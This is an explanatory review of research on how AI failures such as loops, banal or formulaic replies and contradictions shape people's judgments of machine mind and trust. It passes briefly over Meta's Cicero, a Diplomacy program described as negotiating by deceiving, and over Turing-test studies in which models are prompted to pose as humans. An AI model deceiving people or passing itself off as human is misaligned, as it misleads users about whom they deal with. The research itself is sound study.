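# How Error Patterns Shape Human Judgments of Machine Mindedness and Trustworthiness

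## How people judge whether a machine has a mind and deserves trust

People judge both whether a machine they use has a mind, meaning that it can think, intend or feel, and whether to depend on it. Psychologists call the first judgment mind perception, and it can be right or wrong. Few users can settle either question by inspecting the machine's workings, so they go by what it does, including how it goes wrong. Research on these judgments began in social psychology and the study of robots, and much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

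Those models have jagged capabilities, meaning they are strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones. A model that contributes to new mathematics can miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is a test built from such lapses. One of its 544 prompts asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies miss the correct answer, which is four. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to get every repeat and every close variant of a question right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar contrast, though possibly from two different systems. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a clock-reading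 test read analog clocks correctly about half the time.

People who see the same model write a mathematical proof and miscount mugs might treat one result as the real measure of its ability and explain the other away. One observer might conclude that the model never understood the mathematics and must have produced the proof by elaborate copying, since anything that understood a proof could surely count mugs. Another might conclude that the proof shows what the model can do and that the miscount was a slip, like those a tired mathematician makes.

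Observers can also disagree about what kind of fault they have seen. In the experiment reported in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), a robot picked up the wrong object and put it in the wrong place, and some participants attributed this to disobedience rather than a lack of ability. Calling the robot disobedient implies that it has something like a will.

### Agency and experience

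The usual way of measuring perceived mind goes back to a one-page article. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, questioned the common assumption that things simply have more or less mind. They put up an online survey with thirteen characters: seven living humans (among them a fetus, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent), a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that communicated through gaze, facial expressions and babbling. A respondent picked one of eighteen mental capacities and compared every possible pair of characters on it, 78 pairs in all, using a five-point scale that ran from "much more" one character to "much more" the other. The wording was plain. Gray and colleagues asked which character was:

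- "more capable of feeling afraid or fearful" (fear)
- "more capable of experiencing physical or emotional pain" (pain)
- "more capable of exercising self-restraint over desires, emotions, or impulses" (self-control)

The idea that a mind has two sides came from the analysis of 2,399 completed surveys, and nobody had suggested it to respondents. For each capacity, the researchers averaged the answers into a score for every character, which gave eighteen lists of thirteen scores. They checked which lists rose and fell together, then used principal components analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying axes that can stand in for many correlated measurements. Each capacity contributes one unit of variation, for a total of eighteen. One axis accounted for 15.85 units, or 88 percent, and a second accounted for 1.46, or 8 percent.

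The researchers interpreted the axes by checking how closely each capacity matched each axis. Hunger matched the first axis almost perfectly (0.97, where 1 is a perfect match) and the second hardly at all (0.15). Self-control showed the opposite pattern, with 0.18 on the first and 0.97 on the second. The first axis also included fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and the researchers named it "experience", the perceived capacity to feel. The second also included planning, memory, communication and thought, and they named it "agency", the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

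Agency and experience relate to different moral judgments. How much a character seemed to deserve punishment for causing a death correlated much more strongly with its perceived agency (0.82) than with its perceived experience (0.22). How painful people would find it to harm the character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). People who see a machine as having agency but no experience may therefore blame it without pitying it.

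Researchers still disagree about whether people perceive minds along just two dimensions, experience and agency. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, pointed out that many of the original capacities scored almost equally on both (consciousness scored 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency), and that agency grouped together capacities as different as planning, memory, morality and reading other people's emotions. Using a longer list of capacities, Malle found three dimensions, two of which sometimes split in two, making five in total.

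Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that each of the original respondents had compared many characters on a single capacity, which shows how people tell beings apart but not which capacities they think belong together. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate a single character, such as a beetle or a robot, on forty capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, which they called body (hunger, pain), heart (pride, guilt, self-restraint) and mind (remembering, seeing, working toward a goal). When they went back to having participants compare characters, they found agency and experience again. The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things.

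A third group of researchers argues for a single dimension. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate about forty entities, from rocks and viruses to teenagers and the United Nations. They found that one axis, running from no mind to a highly developed mind, accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation. They used only eleven capacities across their four studies, and they accept that a longer list might change the result. Their finding conflicts less with the 2007 one than it seems to, because the first axis in 2007 already accounted for nearly all the variation. The dispute is over whether the small remainder should count as a separate dimension.

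The distinction between agency and experience probably matters for machines, since people tend to credit them with some planning and almost no feeling, and a single score would hide that difference. But the two dimensions don't always separate clearly, even for machines. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, the 2007 set of mental capacities produced three factors for a robot in one experiment, until the researchers forced the analysis to yield two. *Perceived AGI* (2026) treats the number of dimensions as unsettled and adopts four as a convenience for engineers. Most work on people's reactions to machines still uses agency and experience.

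### Where people place AI systems

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of how people judge machine minds, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They asked 975 people in the United States to each rate thirteen entities on scales from 0 to 100. The entities were drawn from fourteen AI systems and twelve other things, including a rock, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human, and each was shown with a picture and a short description. Two questions measured agency by asking how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control." Two more asked about its capacity for pain and for pleasure.

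On agency, the AI systems scored from 21.85, for a robot puppy called Jennie, to 39.42, for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy by negotiating and deceiving. A rock scored 4.01 and an adult human 93.72. Every AI system scored above the inanimate objects and below an ant. But participants also rated ants above chickens, perhaps because the ant's description mentioned building nests and defending a colony. Several of the AI systems were statistically level with a chicken, and Cicero was level with a human toddler. ChatGPT was in the middle of the AI group.

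Scores for experience were low, ranging from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie, which still scored far below the ant. ChatGPT's score was indistinguishable from a rock's. Ladak and colleagues note that Kismet showed the same imbalance in 2007, when people rated it moderate in agency and about equal to a dead person in experience.

AI systems have improved a great deal since people gave these ratings, but the pattern of answers has stayed the same. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans the same four questions about the AI systems they use, and 66 percent answered zero for both pain and pleasure. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, who rated AI in general 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

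The choice of dimensions affects how much mind a chatbot appears to have. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 470 people without a background in AI rate language models on forty capacities, and grouped the answers into body, heart and mind. The mind items averaged 4.68 out of 7, compared with 2.63 for heart and 1.66 for body. This grouping puts remembering and communicating under mind and self-control under heart, whereas the 2007 scheme counts all three as agency. The question about self-control may therefore account for much of a low agency score for ChatGPT.

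Ratings also change easily. In the same experiment, a video of under five minutes that presented language models as companions raised the average rating across all forty capacities to 3.37, compared with 2.89 among people who saw no video. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, in which describing an AI as sentient led people to attribute more mind to it than describing it as autonomous did. If a few sentences can change the judgment, a striking failure might well do so too. The 26-entity study did not test this, because its participants read short summaries of what each system can do and never saw one fail. It also used only two questions per dimension and only American participants.

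### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system when it might fail. Reliance is using the system or following its output. A person can have one without the other, as when a driver distrusts a navigation app but still takes the turn it suggests. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves trust, given how well it performs. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the system on a task matches the system's performance on that task.

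Suppose an AI system reads handwritten invoices and gets 90 out of every 100 right. A clerk who expects about 90 correct readings is well calibrated. A clerk who expects 99 overtrusts the system and will let errors through. One who expects 60 trusts it too little and will retype a lot of good work, or at least that is what the clerk's trust would predict. With an hour to go before a deadline, the same clerk may accept 95 of the readings unchecked, and then reliance is high while trust is low. (Expected accuracy is only a stand-in for trust, since people also weigh what a mistake would cost them.)

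Suppose the system also has to count the pages in each file, and gets the count right only half the time. The clerk who expects it to be right 90 times out of 100 is still well calibrated on invoices but badly overtrusts it on page counts. Such differences are normal for systems with jagged capabilities, so a single level of trust in "the AI" will be wrong for some tasks. Even on one task, it may take more than one number to describe performance. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested look nearly perfect to someone who needs one answer, but noticeably weaker to someone who needs the same kind of answer to be right every time.

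Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a behavioral measure, the amount participants would bid to use an AI tool, and reported that seeing more errors reduced use. Asking the same participants how much they trusted the tool might have produced a different result.

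### Five kinds of failure

Five kinds of failure come up again and again in arguments about machine minds. The specimens here are invented.

A loop is a failure in which a system repeats the same words or actions without progress. An AI agent looking for a missing file might write:

> The file is not in this folder, so I will check the folder again.  
> The file is not in this folder, so I will check the folder again.

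Banality is output so generic or formulaic that it could have been written for anyone. A woman asks for a few words to read at the funeral of her grandmother, who repaired radios and cheated at cards, and gets:

> She touched the lives of everyone who knew her.  
> Though she is gone, her memory will live on in our hearts.

Inconsistency means contradictory answers or behavior from one system on the same or equivalent matters. A traveler asks about a train, then asks again in slightly different words:

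> Yes, the 14:10 runs on Sundays.  
> There is no 14:10 service on a Sunday.

An easy-task failure is a mistake on a task that most people would find trivial. Here a system that has just solved a page of differential equations reads back a shopping list:

> Your list has four items:  
> bread, salt, onions.

"Trivial" here means trivial for people. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* similarly distinguishes errors on hard tasks, which fit the order of difficulty suggested by human performance, from errors on easy tasks, which contradict it.

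A fluent falsehood is a false statement in language that is well formed, natural and easy to read. There was no such treaty as this one:

The Treaty of Varnholt (1743) ended a long quarrel over herring tolls. Its third article is the earliest known limit on fishing in the Baltic.

These failures differ in how easily a user can notice them. A loop is obvious to anyone looking at the screen. Users will notice the contradiction about the train only if they ask twice, and the problem with the treaty only if they know some Baltic history or check. A banal response may contain no errors, since every word of the funeral speech may be true. A user's impression of a system therefore depends partly on which of its failures are visible, and may not reflect how often it fails.

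### Three views of what errors do

How people perceive a mind and whether a mind exists are separate questions. Cicero's score of 39 out of 100 for agency reflects what its raters perceived, and they may have rated it too high or too low. We need other arguments to establish what causes a loop or a miscount, and whether such an error is evidence that a mind is missing. Perceptions still matter, as Banks and Li point out about AI companions, because the belief that someone is there shapes the relationship, for good and ill, whether or not anyone is. It is less clear whether the same belief also governs trust.

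There are three main views of how errors affect these perceptions. The first is that loops, banality and inconsistency make a machine seem mindless, because its behavior looks automatic, with no one directing it. The second is that some errors make a machine seem more likely to have a mind, because people attribute unexpected behavior to intentions, moods or human weakness. The third is that fluent language outweighs errors, so people keep crediting a system with understanding as long as it speaks well.

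## The view that loops, banality and inconsistency make a machine seem mindless

People ordinarily expect a mind to notice what it is doing, to have some views of its own, and to hold roughly the same beliefs over the course of a day. A machine stuck in a loop seems not to notice that it is repeating itself. Banal answers suggest that it has no views of its own, and inconsistent answers suggest that it has no lasting self or beliefs.

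Researchers could easily test this view by making a chatbot repeat itself for half of their participants, keeping everything else the same, and asking everyone how well it can plan, control itself, and feel pain or pleasure. None of the studies below did this for loops, banality or contradiction. They measured related things, such as whether a judge took a program for a person, how conscious a passage seemed, or whether two answers agreed. The case for the view therefore rests partly on argument, and how much each study supports it depends on what the researchers asked people.

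### Loops

The argument from loops is that changing course after repeated failure is one of the main signs that a person is aware of what she is doing. Someone who has lost her keys may look in the same drawer twice, but by the third time she will probably swear, or laugh at herself, and try her coat pockets. A program that checks the same folder forty times gives no sign that it remembers the last attempt, has compared the result with its goal, or minds the wasted time.

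Memory, planning and self-control count toward agency, and boredom or frustration toward experience, so a loop should lower both scores. The drop in agency should be larger, because people credit machines with so little experience to begin with. (An observer might instead take a stuck machine for a struggling one, which would help the rival view that errors can make a machine seem more minded.)

The nearest evidence concerns ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It picks out a keyword in what the user types and turns the sentence back as a question, or uses a stock phrase if it finds no keyword. In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with an unseen partner and decides whether the partner is a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2024) included ELIZA in one such experiment with 500 people, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*.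 Each interrogator had five minutes with a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, then gave a verdict, their confidence in it and a reason. Interrogators judged ELIZA human in 22 percent of games, compared with 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for humans. Those who recognized ELIZA as a machine mostly cited its unnatural responses and lack of contextual awareness.

A looping system lacks contextual awareness, so the result fits the view that loops make a machine seem mindless. But "lacks contextual awareness" would also describe a partner that ignores questions or changes the subject, and ELIZA differs from a person in too many ways for repetition alone to explain why most interrogators identified it as a machine. About one in five interrogators still took it for a human.

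*Perceived AGI*, a conceptual paper, lists bland repetition among the reasons why capable chatbots feel flat. It proposes that people recognize a character by a particular kind of variation. A person rarely repeats herself exactly, but her choices add up over time to a recognizable voice. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis. If it is right, a chatbot can fail to have a character in two ways. It can repeat itself by always choosing the safest continuation, or it can vary without a consistent pattern, which happens when developers loosen the settings that control how a model picks its words.

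The paper also suggests keeping the underlying model fixed and changing only how repetitive or consistent it is, so that researchers don't mistake a system that seems less capable for one that seems less minded. Even then, the result might not apply to loops, because a chatbot can be repetitive without being stuck, as when it opens every reply with the same compliment.

### Banality

The invented funeral speech would suit any grandmother. People show a point of view largely through what they include, leave out and find funny. A banal text shows almost no such selection, so its reader learns nothing about the author and may reasonably wonder whether there is one. This argument covers more cases than the one about loops because it also applies to output without mistakes.

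Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, looked for the features of a chatbot's text that make it seem conscious. They held 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, and extracted 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features:

- self-reflection (the AI describes itself as a distinct entity and examines its internal states)
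- logical reasoning
- empathy (it recognizes other people's feelings)
- emotionality (it expresses feelings of its own)
- knowledge
- fluency
- unexpectedness (it makes novel connections, beyond typical patterns)
- subjective expressiveness (it offers a distinct perspective, beyond stating facts or agreeing)

Separately, 123 people in South Korea read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, again from 1 to 5. They knew that an AI had written the text.

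The researchers then fitted a linear regression for each participant. This method looks for the set of weights that comes closest to reproducing that person's 99 ratings from the feature scores:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × self-reflection + b₂ × logical reasoning + … + b₈ × subjective expressiveness + error

Suppose a participant's weight for emotionality is 0.5. If two passages differ by one point on emotionality and are equal on the other seven features, the equation predicts that she will rate the more emotional passage half a point higher. A negative weight means that more of a feature goes with lower ratings. Fitting a separate equation for each person allows for differences in what people respond to, which an equation for the average participant would hide.

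For 82 of the 123 participants, the eight features together predicted the ratings better than chance, after a correction for multiple tests. Among those 82, self-reflection had a statistically significant positive weight for 39 people and emotionality for 35. Knowledge was the main negative feature, with a significant negative weight for 39. The AI's recognition of someone else's feelings (empathy) made little difference, much less than its statements about its own feelings.

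The result for knowledge fits the argument about banality, since reciting facts reveals little about whoever recites them. But reciting facts well is not a failure, and banality was not among the eight features. Its nearest opposites were unexpectedness and subjective expressiveness. When Kang and colleagues sorted participants into seven groups by how they weighted the features, each of these two stood out in only one group, though they should have carried the most weight if banality were the main thing that makes text seem mindless. Fluency raised ratings in one group and lowered them in another. The finding on self-reflection arguably supports the argument about loops more, because a system that comments on its own states at least appears to notice them, but no participant saw a loop.

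The researchers did not alter the passages, so they could only observe which features went with which ratings. An emotional passage might also be longer or more personal, and a regression can control only for what the researchers scored. The feature scores may also be rough. The paper describes the three scorers as reaching consensus when they differed by more than four points, but scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most four. The researchers also used a loose limit to check that the features were distinct, allowing the other seven to account for up to 90 percent of the variation in one of them. With that much overlap, a regression can barely separate one feature's association with the ratings from another's.

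A more basic difficulty is that self-reflection and perceived consciousness are close to the same thing. A passage scores high on self-reflection when the AI describes its inner states, and participants then judged whether the AI had inner states. Some participants may have believed the descriptions. If so, a conventional paragraph about wonder and uncertainty could get a high consciousness rating, and its banality would not lower that rating as long as it was about the machine's own feelings.

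Experiments by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone come closer to how psychologists usually measure mind perception. They asked people how much agency and experience they saw in ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short samples of replies, and others chatted with the systems live. *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a column on QOSHE by one of the researchers, summarizes the four experiments. Even brief exposure tended to raise perceived agency and sometimes perceived experience. Reading samples sometimes raised perceived mind more than a live conversation did.

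The researchers' explanation is that people who could ask anything often asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, and got plain factual answers. The prepared samples showed more humor, creativity and unusual reasoning. People who chatted therefore saw duller output from the same system. This fits the negative weight for knowledge in the Korean ratings. It is also the closest any of these studies comes to comparing bland with lively output on agency and experience.

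This is still an after-the-fact explanation. Reading and chatting also differ in effort and in how many replies a person sees, and either difference could matter. An experiment that gave the live group a list of playful questions would help separate these effects from the effect of blandness. The column also reports no fall in perceived mind after live conversations, so dull answers may have added less to the impression of a mind without reducing it.

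Turing test judges sometimes mention banality. In the 500-person experiment, 43 percent of the reasons judges gave concerned linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, and 24 percent concerned social and emotional qualities, such as humor and personality. Only 10 percent concerned knowledge or reasoning. Style also ranked first in an earlier public test by Jones and Bergen (2024), at 35 percent, followed by social and emotional qualities at 27 percent. When judges in the 500-person experiment labeled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a real human as an AI, their most common complaints were that the partner was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality.

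Of these complaints, only a lack of personality resembles banality. A forced persona is closer to the opposite, since the character is overdone. The researchers had told both GPT models to play a terse young person who used slang and made occasional spelling mistakes, so the interrogators saw little of the usual assistant style.

A three-party test from 2025 shows the effect of that style more clearly. A judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and picks the human, so a machine indistinguishable from a person would be picked half the time. The researchers tested the same models with and without instructions to play a particular character. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time with the instructions and 36 percent without them. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56 and 38 percent. Judges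 picked the baseline, GPT-4o, 21 percent of the time, about as often as ELIZA (23 percent).

GPT-4.5 had the same underlying abilities in both conditions, so its manner must have made the difference. It is harder to say whether blandness revealed it as a machine, because a persona can change length, politeness, vocabulary and accuracy all at once. According to UC San Diego, the researcher Jones attributes the judges' choices to tone, directness, humor and fallibility. His colleague Bergen thinks the models won by making mistakes as a human would, which supports the rival view of errors.

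Judging that something is an AI also differs from judging that it has no mind. A judge can correctly identify GPT-4 and still think that it plans and reasons, and Bergen now says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Interrogators in the 2024 experiment mistook humans for machines in a third of games. One did so with complete confidence because the partner was slow to answer and would not say where they grew up. That interrogator surely still believed that humans have minds, but uninformative replies had misled them about whether this partner was human.

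### Formulaic replies and repeated exposure

People can like formulaic language a great deal. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared replies by humans and by language models to people who had posted on Reddit looking for support. They broke each reply into a sequence drawn from ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating someone's feelings, giving advice or disclosing a similar experience, and then searched for sequences that fitted many replies. The commonest opening is easy to recognize in an invented reply to a man whose brother has stopped calling:

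> I'm so sorry you are going through this. You have phoned your brother every week and heard nothing back, and anyone would feel hurt by that. You might try writing him a short letter.

The writer expresses sympathy, paraphrases the man's post, validates his feelings and ends with advice. In their first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues found this kind of opening, allowing for some repetition and a few optional steps, in 88 to 92 percent of replies from three models and 61 percent of replies by human writers with a background in psychology. Longer versions of the template fitted 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and covered most of their text. In a separate sample with newer models, they fitted 60 to 83 percent of replies. None of the model replies in the first study disclosed a personal experience, while 17 percent of the human replies did.

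Raters nevertheless found the models' replies more empathic, with average scores between 4.14 and 4.20 for the three models and 3.71 for the human writers. In one review that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, all 19 effect sizes also favored AI. But people rate a reply lower when they are told that an AI wrote it, regardless of who actually did.

This counts against the simple claim that formulaic output makes a bad impression, but it doesn't refute the claim that such output makes a machine seem mindless. The raters judged empathy and were not asked about agency or experience. Someone could give a chatbot's reply top marks for empathy while thinking that the chatbot feels nothing, just as a person can find a printed sympathy card kind without supposing that the printer cares.

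The template is also very hard to notice in a single reply. The message to the man with the silent brother looks personal because it mentions his weekly phone calls. Gueorguieva and colleagues could see the pattern because they had thousands of replies to compare. The funeral speech is different, since anyone can tell on a first reading that it would fit somebody else. Defenders of the view could therefore say that formulaic replies count against a system only when a user has met the same sequence of sympathy, paraphrase and advice so many times that it starts to sound recorded.

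That is plausible, but the little evidence on familiarity points the other way. In the Korean study, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often thought it more likely that Claude 3 Opus was conscious, with rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.31 respectively. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1, so both are moderate associations. The column on QOSHE likewise reports that people with more prior exposure to chatbots tended to attribute more mind to them. *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis covering eleven experiments, reports that lonelier people saw more experience, but not more agency, in language models, and that the strength of this link depended on their prior exposure.

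Such correlations are weak evidence about the effect of repetition. Frequent users may have been the people most inclined to see minds in chatbots from the start, and people put off by stock replies may have stopped using chatbots. Kanero and Azmat (2026), in *Feeling Sorry for Someone?*, avoided this problem by assigning 184 people to listen to short or long episodes of a podcast with AI hosts. The longer episodes led listeners to attribute more experience to the hosts, especially listeners who were more empathic. But a long episode isn't necessarily repetitive, and a single session can't show how a user feels after three months. To test the long-term effect of repetition, researchers would have to send people many replies over several weeks, formulaic for half of them and varied but of similar quality for the rest, and regularly ask them all about agency and experience.

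### Inconsistency

If a friend says that the 14:10 train runs on Sundays and denies it five minutes later, she has usually changed her mind and can explain why, perhaps because she checked the timetable. If a system gives both answers with equal confidence and never mentions the conflict, an observer may conclude that neither answer expressed a belief, because a belief should stay the same when the question is reworded.

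Contradictions about the system itself seem to do even more damage to the impression that it has a mind. A chatbot might describe itself as only a program in one reply and as self-aware in the next. Someone who reads both may reasonably doubt that either describes anything real. Being wrong about a subject like trains does little to make a person seem mindless, but people expect one another to give a fairly stable account of who they are.

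Inconsistency can affect what people think of a machine's mind only if they notice it. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (Prestes, 2026) gives some idea of what they notice. Prestes asked five small language models 21 questions about identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection. Each model answered each question ten times at each of three temperature settings, which control how random its choice of words is, for a total of 3,150 answers. The models kept no memory from one question to the next. Ten people, with backgrounds ranging from philosophy and law to software testing, then each rated the same 80 pairs of answers from 1 (strongly inconsistent) to 5 (fully consistent). Prestes told them to ignore accuracy, writing quality and fluency.

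Prestes compared people's average ratings of consistency with several automatic measures. The ratings had almost no relation to the number of words two answers shared (a rank correlation of 0.07) or to a measure of their similarity in meaning (0.08). They were much more closely related to the scores of a second language model, trained to detect whether one text implies or contradicts another. Pairs with higher contradiction scores tended to get lower ratings (−0.71), and those with higher implication scores tended to get higher ones (0.80).

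The raters evidently did not mistake similar wording for consistency. "I remember our earlier conversations" and "I do not remember our earlier conversations" share nearly all their words but cannot both be true. The raters also did not seem to treat variety as inconsistency. One of the models, StableLM Zephyr, shows the difference. At higher temperatures, its answers to a given question became less alike in meaning, but the automatic measure found fewer contradictions among them. An observer who wants a stable self might accept a system that describes itself differently each time, as long as the descriptions are compatible.

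Some features of the design probably made the raters look more perceptive than ordinary users. They saw the two answers side by side and knew they were judging consistency, whereas a user might see the second answer a week after the first. Prestes also included clearly consistent and clearly inconsistent pairs, which tends to strengthen correlations. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, although their averages were reliable. The models were small, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At the middle temperature, the automatic measure found contradictions in 9 to 32 percent of answer pairs, depending on the model. Current commercial systems, many of which keep a memory of earlier conversations, may contradict themselves much less.

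The larger gap is that Prestes asked about consistency but not about mind. His results make it likely that people can detect contradictory self-descriptions when the descriptions are in front of them. We can only guess whether they then see the system as having less agency or less capacity to feel.

The effect may depend on how the system handles the contradiction. *Perceived AGI* proposes that people see evidence of a mind when a chatbot says it is unsure, admits a mistake or revises something it said earlier. This is a prediction, and the paper has no data for it. If it is right, a system that gave two incompatible answers about the Sunday train could seem more minded afterward, provided it acknowledged the first answer when it gave the second.

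## The view that errors can make a machine seem more minded

People often say a computer has a mind of its own when it malfunctions, but rarely when it works. The psychologist Nicholas Epley makes the same point about cars in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. When your car starts, he says, you have nothing to explain, but when it won't start, "you give it a mind" and get angry at it. If Epley is right, some errors should make a machine seem more minded because they leave its user looking for an explanation.

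### Minds as explanations

Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo built this idea into a general theory of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits or mental states to nonhuman things. Their review *Social Cognition Unbound* names three factors that explain much of the variation in people's tendency to anthropomorphize. The first is elicited agent knowledge, how readily a thing brings to mind what the observer knows about people. The second is sociality motivation, the wish for company. The third is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Errors should affect this third factor most.

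In *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010) also use the example of a car. It seems mindless while it responds predictably to the driver, but it may seem to have a will if it lurches forward during braking. People normally explain things that move by themselves in terms of intentions, desires and feelings, so they explain the car's lurch the same way.

Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests that mental explanations satisfy people because an intention can join scattered events into a pattern, and because knowing what something wants helps to predict what it will do next. People also know human minds better than almost anything else, so they reason from them when they have few facts. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes, and all but one described it as a human drama. Heider thought the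 movements would have been a chaos of unrelated items without motives to connect them.

*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports the main experiments. In the first, people who reported more computer malfunctions also attributed more mind to their computers. This is only a correlation, and people who already think of their computer as having a mind may remember its malfunctions better. In three further studies, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to those that behaved predictably. Brain regions associated with thinking about minds were also more active when participants judged the unpredictable ones.

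In another study, all participants watched videos of the same robot, but only some were paid for predicting what it would do. The paid participants anthropomorphized it more. Both groups saw the same behavior, so the wish to predict it must have made the difference. This is good evidence for the proposed motive, though the study didn't concern errors. Unpredictable behavior isn't always a fault, and of these studies only the correlational one covered machines that had gone wrong.

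### What the theory predicts for a loop

A loop is surprising when it starts and then becomes very easy to predict. Suppose a user begins with no idea whether an agent's next line will repeat the last one, and treats each repeat as evidence about the next. By a standard rule of probability, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another repeat after n repeats in a row is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated probability that the error will recur is one half before any repeats, three quarters after two, and about 91 percent after nine. Perceived mind might therefore rise briefly while the user looks for an explanation, then fall once the pattern is clear. Erratic behavior never forms a clear pattern, so the user keeps needing an explanation and perceived mind should stay higher.

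The theory is thus consistent with the view that loops make a machine seem mindless, and it implies the same about banality, since stock phrases are easy to predict. It differs from that view on inconsistency, because a system is hard to predict if it says the 14:10 runs on Sundays and then says it doesn't, so its contradictions should make it seem more minded. Nobody has tested this directly, and Kang and colleagues' finding on unexpectedness doesn't settle it, because they scored novel connections, not mistakes.

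Even the prediction about loops holds only if the loop is harmless and easy to stop. Waytz describes an experiment in which people saw marbles moved by a magnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so more often. In another set of studies, people played money games against an unknown partner. When they lost or got an unfair share, they were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent than a mindless computer. A user who cannot stop a loop, or who loses an afternoon's work to it, might therefore see malice in it even though every line is predictable.

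### Is agency just a failure to predict?

The LessWrong forum post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* goes much further, proposing that in many cases agency itself, and not just the impression of it, is a product of the observer's inability to explain and predict what something does. A user whose program misbehaves may feel that a hostile intelligence is at work, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. Computer-controlled characters in a game seem less like agents as the player learns their habits. The post argues that humans, too, would be automatons to a being that could predict them perfectly.

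Other forum members objected that dice and coins are unpredictable, but hardly anyone thinks they have minds. The author had already answered part of this objection by distinguishing randomness from uncertainty. Someone who expects a coin to land heads half the time has a useful prediction, even though they can't predict any single toss. They would have no useful prediction about a tornado that kept turning up wherever they ran. One commenter suggested that a thing seems like an agent when our predictions about it do better than chance but can't be made perfect.

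Predictable agents are a harder problem for the proposal. One commenter who had programmed a simulated robot to hunt for food particles knew exactly how it worked, but still credited it with a limited kind of agency. Another pointed out that a game player whose moves are easy to foresee may look stupid but is still making choices. Similarly, a woman who always orders the same lunch keeps her capacity to choose after the waiter learns her order. This point seems decisive against the proposal as an account of what agency is.

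A weaker form of the proposal still holds as a claim about what people perceive, but a commenter argued in reply that predictable players seem robotic only when they are predictably wrong. An expert who could foresee a player's good moves would feel that she understood the player's thinking. Applied to loops, this would mean that an agent checking the same folder forty times looks mindless because it keeps failing, not because it is predictable. An agent that found missing files by the same sensible method every time would be just as predictable but would probably seem more intelligent.

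### Faulty and cheating robots

In 1966, psychologists reported that a blunder can make a very capable person more attractive, which they called the pratfall effect. In *To Err Is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) predicted that people would also like a faulty robot more and find it more humanlike, but less intelligent.

The researchers had 45 people, mostly university students, talk to a small humanoid robot called NAO, which a hidden researcher controlled. The robot asked them questions about robots, then told them what to build with Lego. It made no mistakes with 24 participants and eight with each of the other 21. These included interrupting an answer, falling silent for fifteen seconds and telling the participant to throw blocks on the floor. Two of the eight were loops, in which it repeated a question six times and got stuck on the word "yellow".

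Afterward, participants rated the robot from 1 to 5. Those who had met the faulty robot liked it more (4.30, compared with 3.93) and found it about equally intelligent (3.33, compared with 3.23). They rated it lower on anthropomorphism (1.97, compared with 2.33). The researchers had predicted the opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant.

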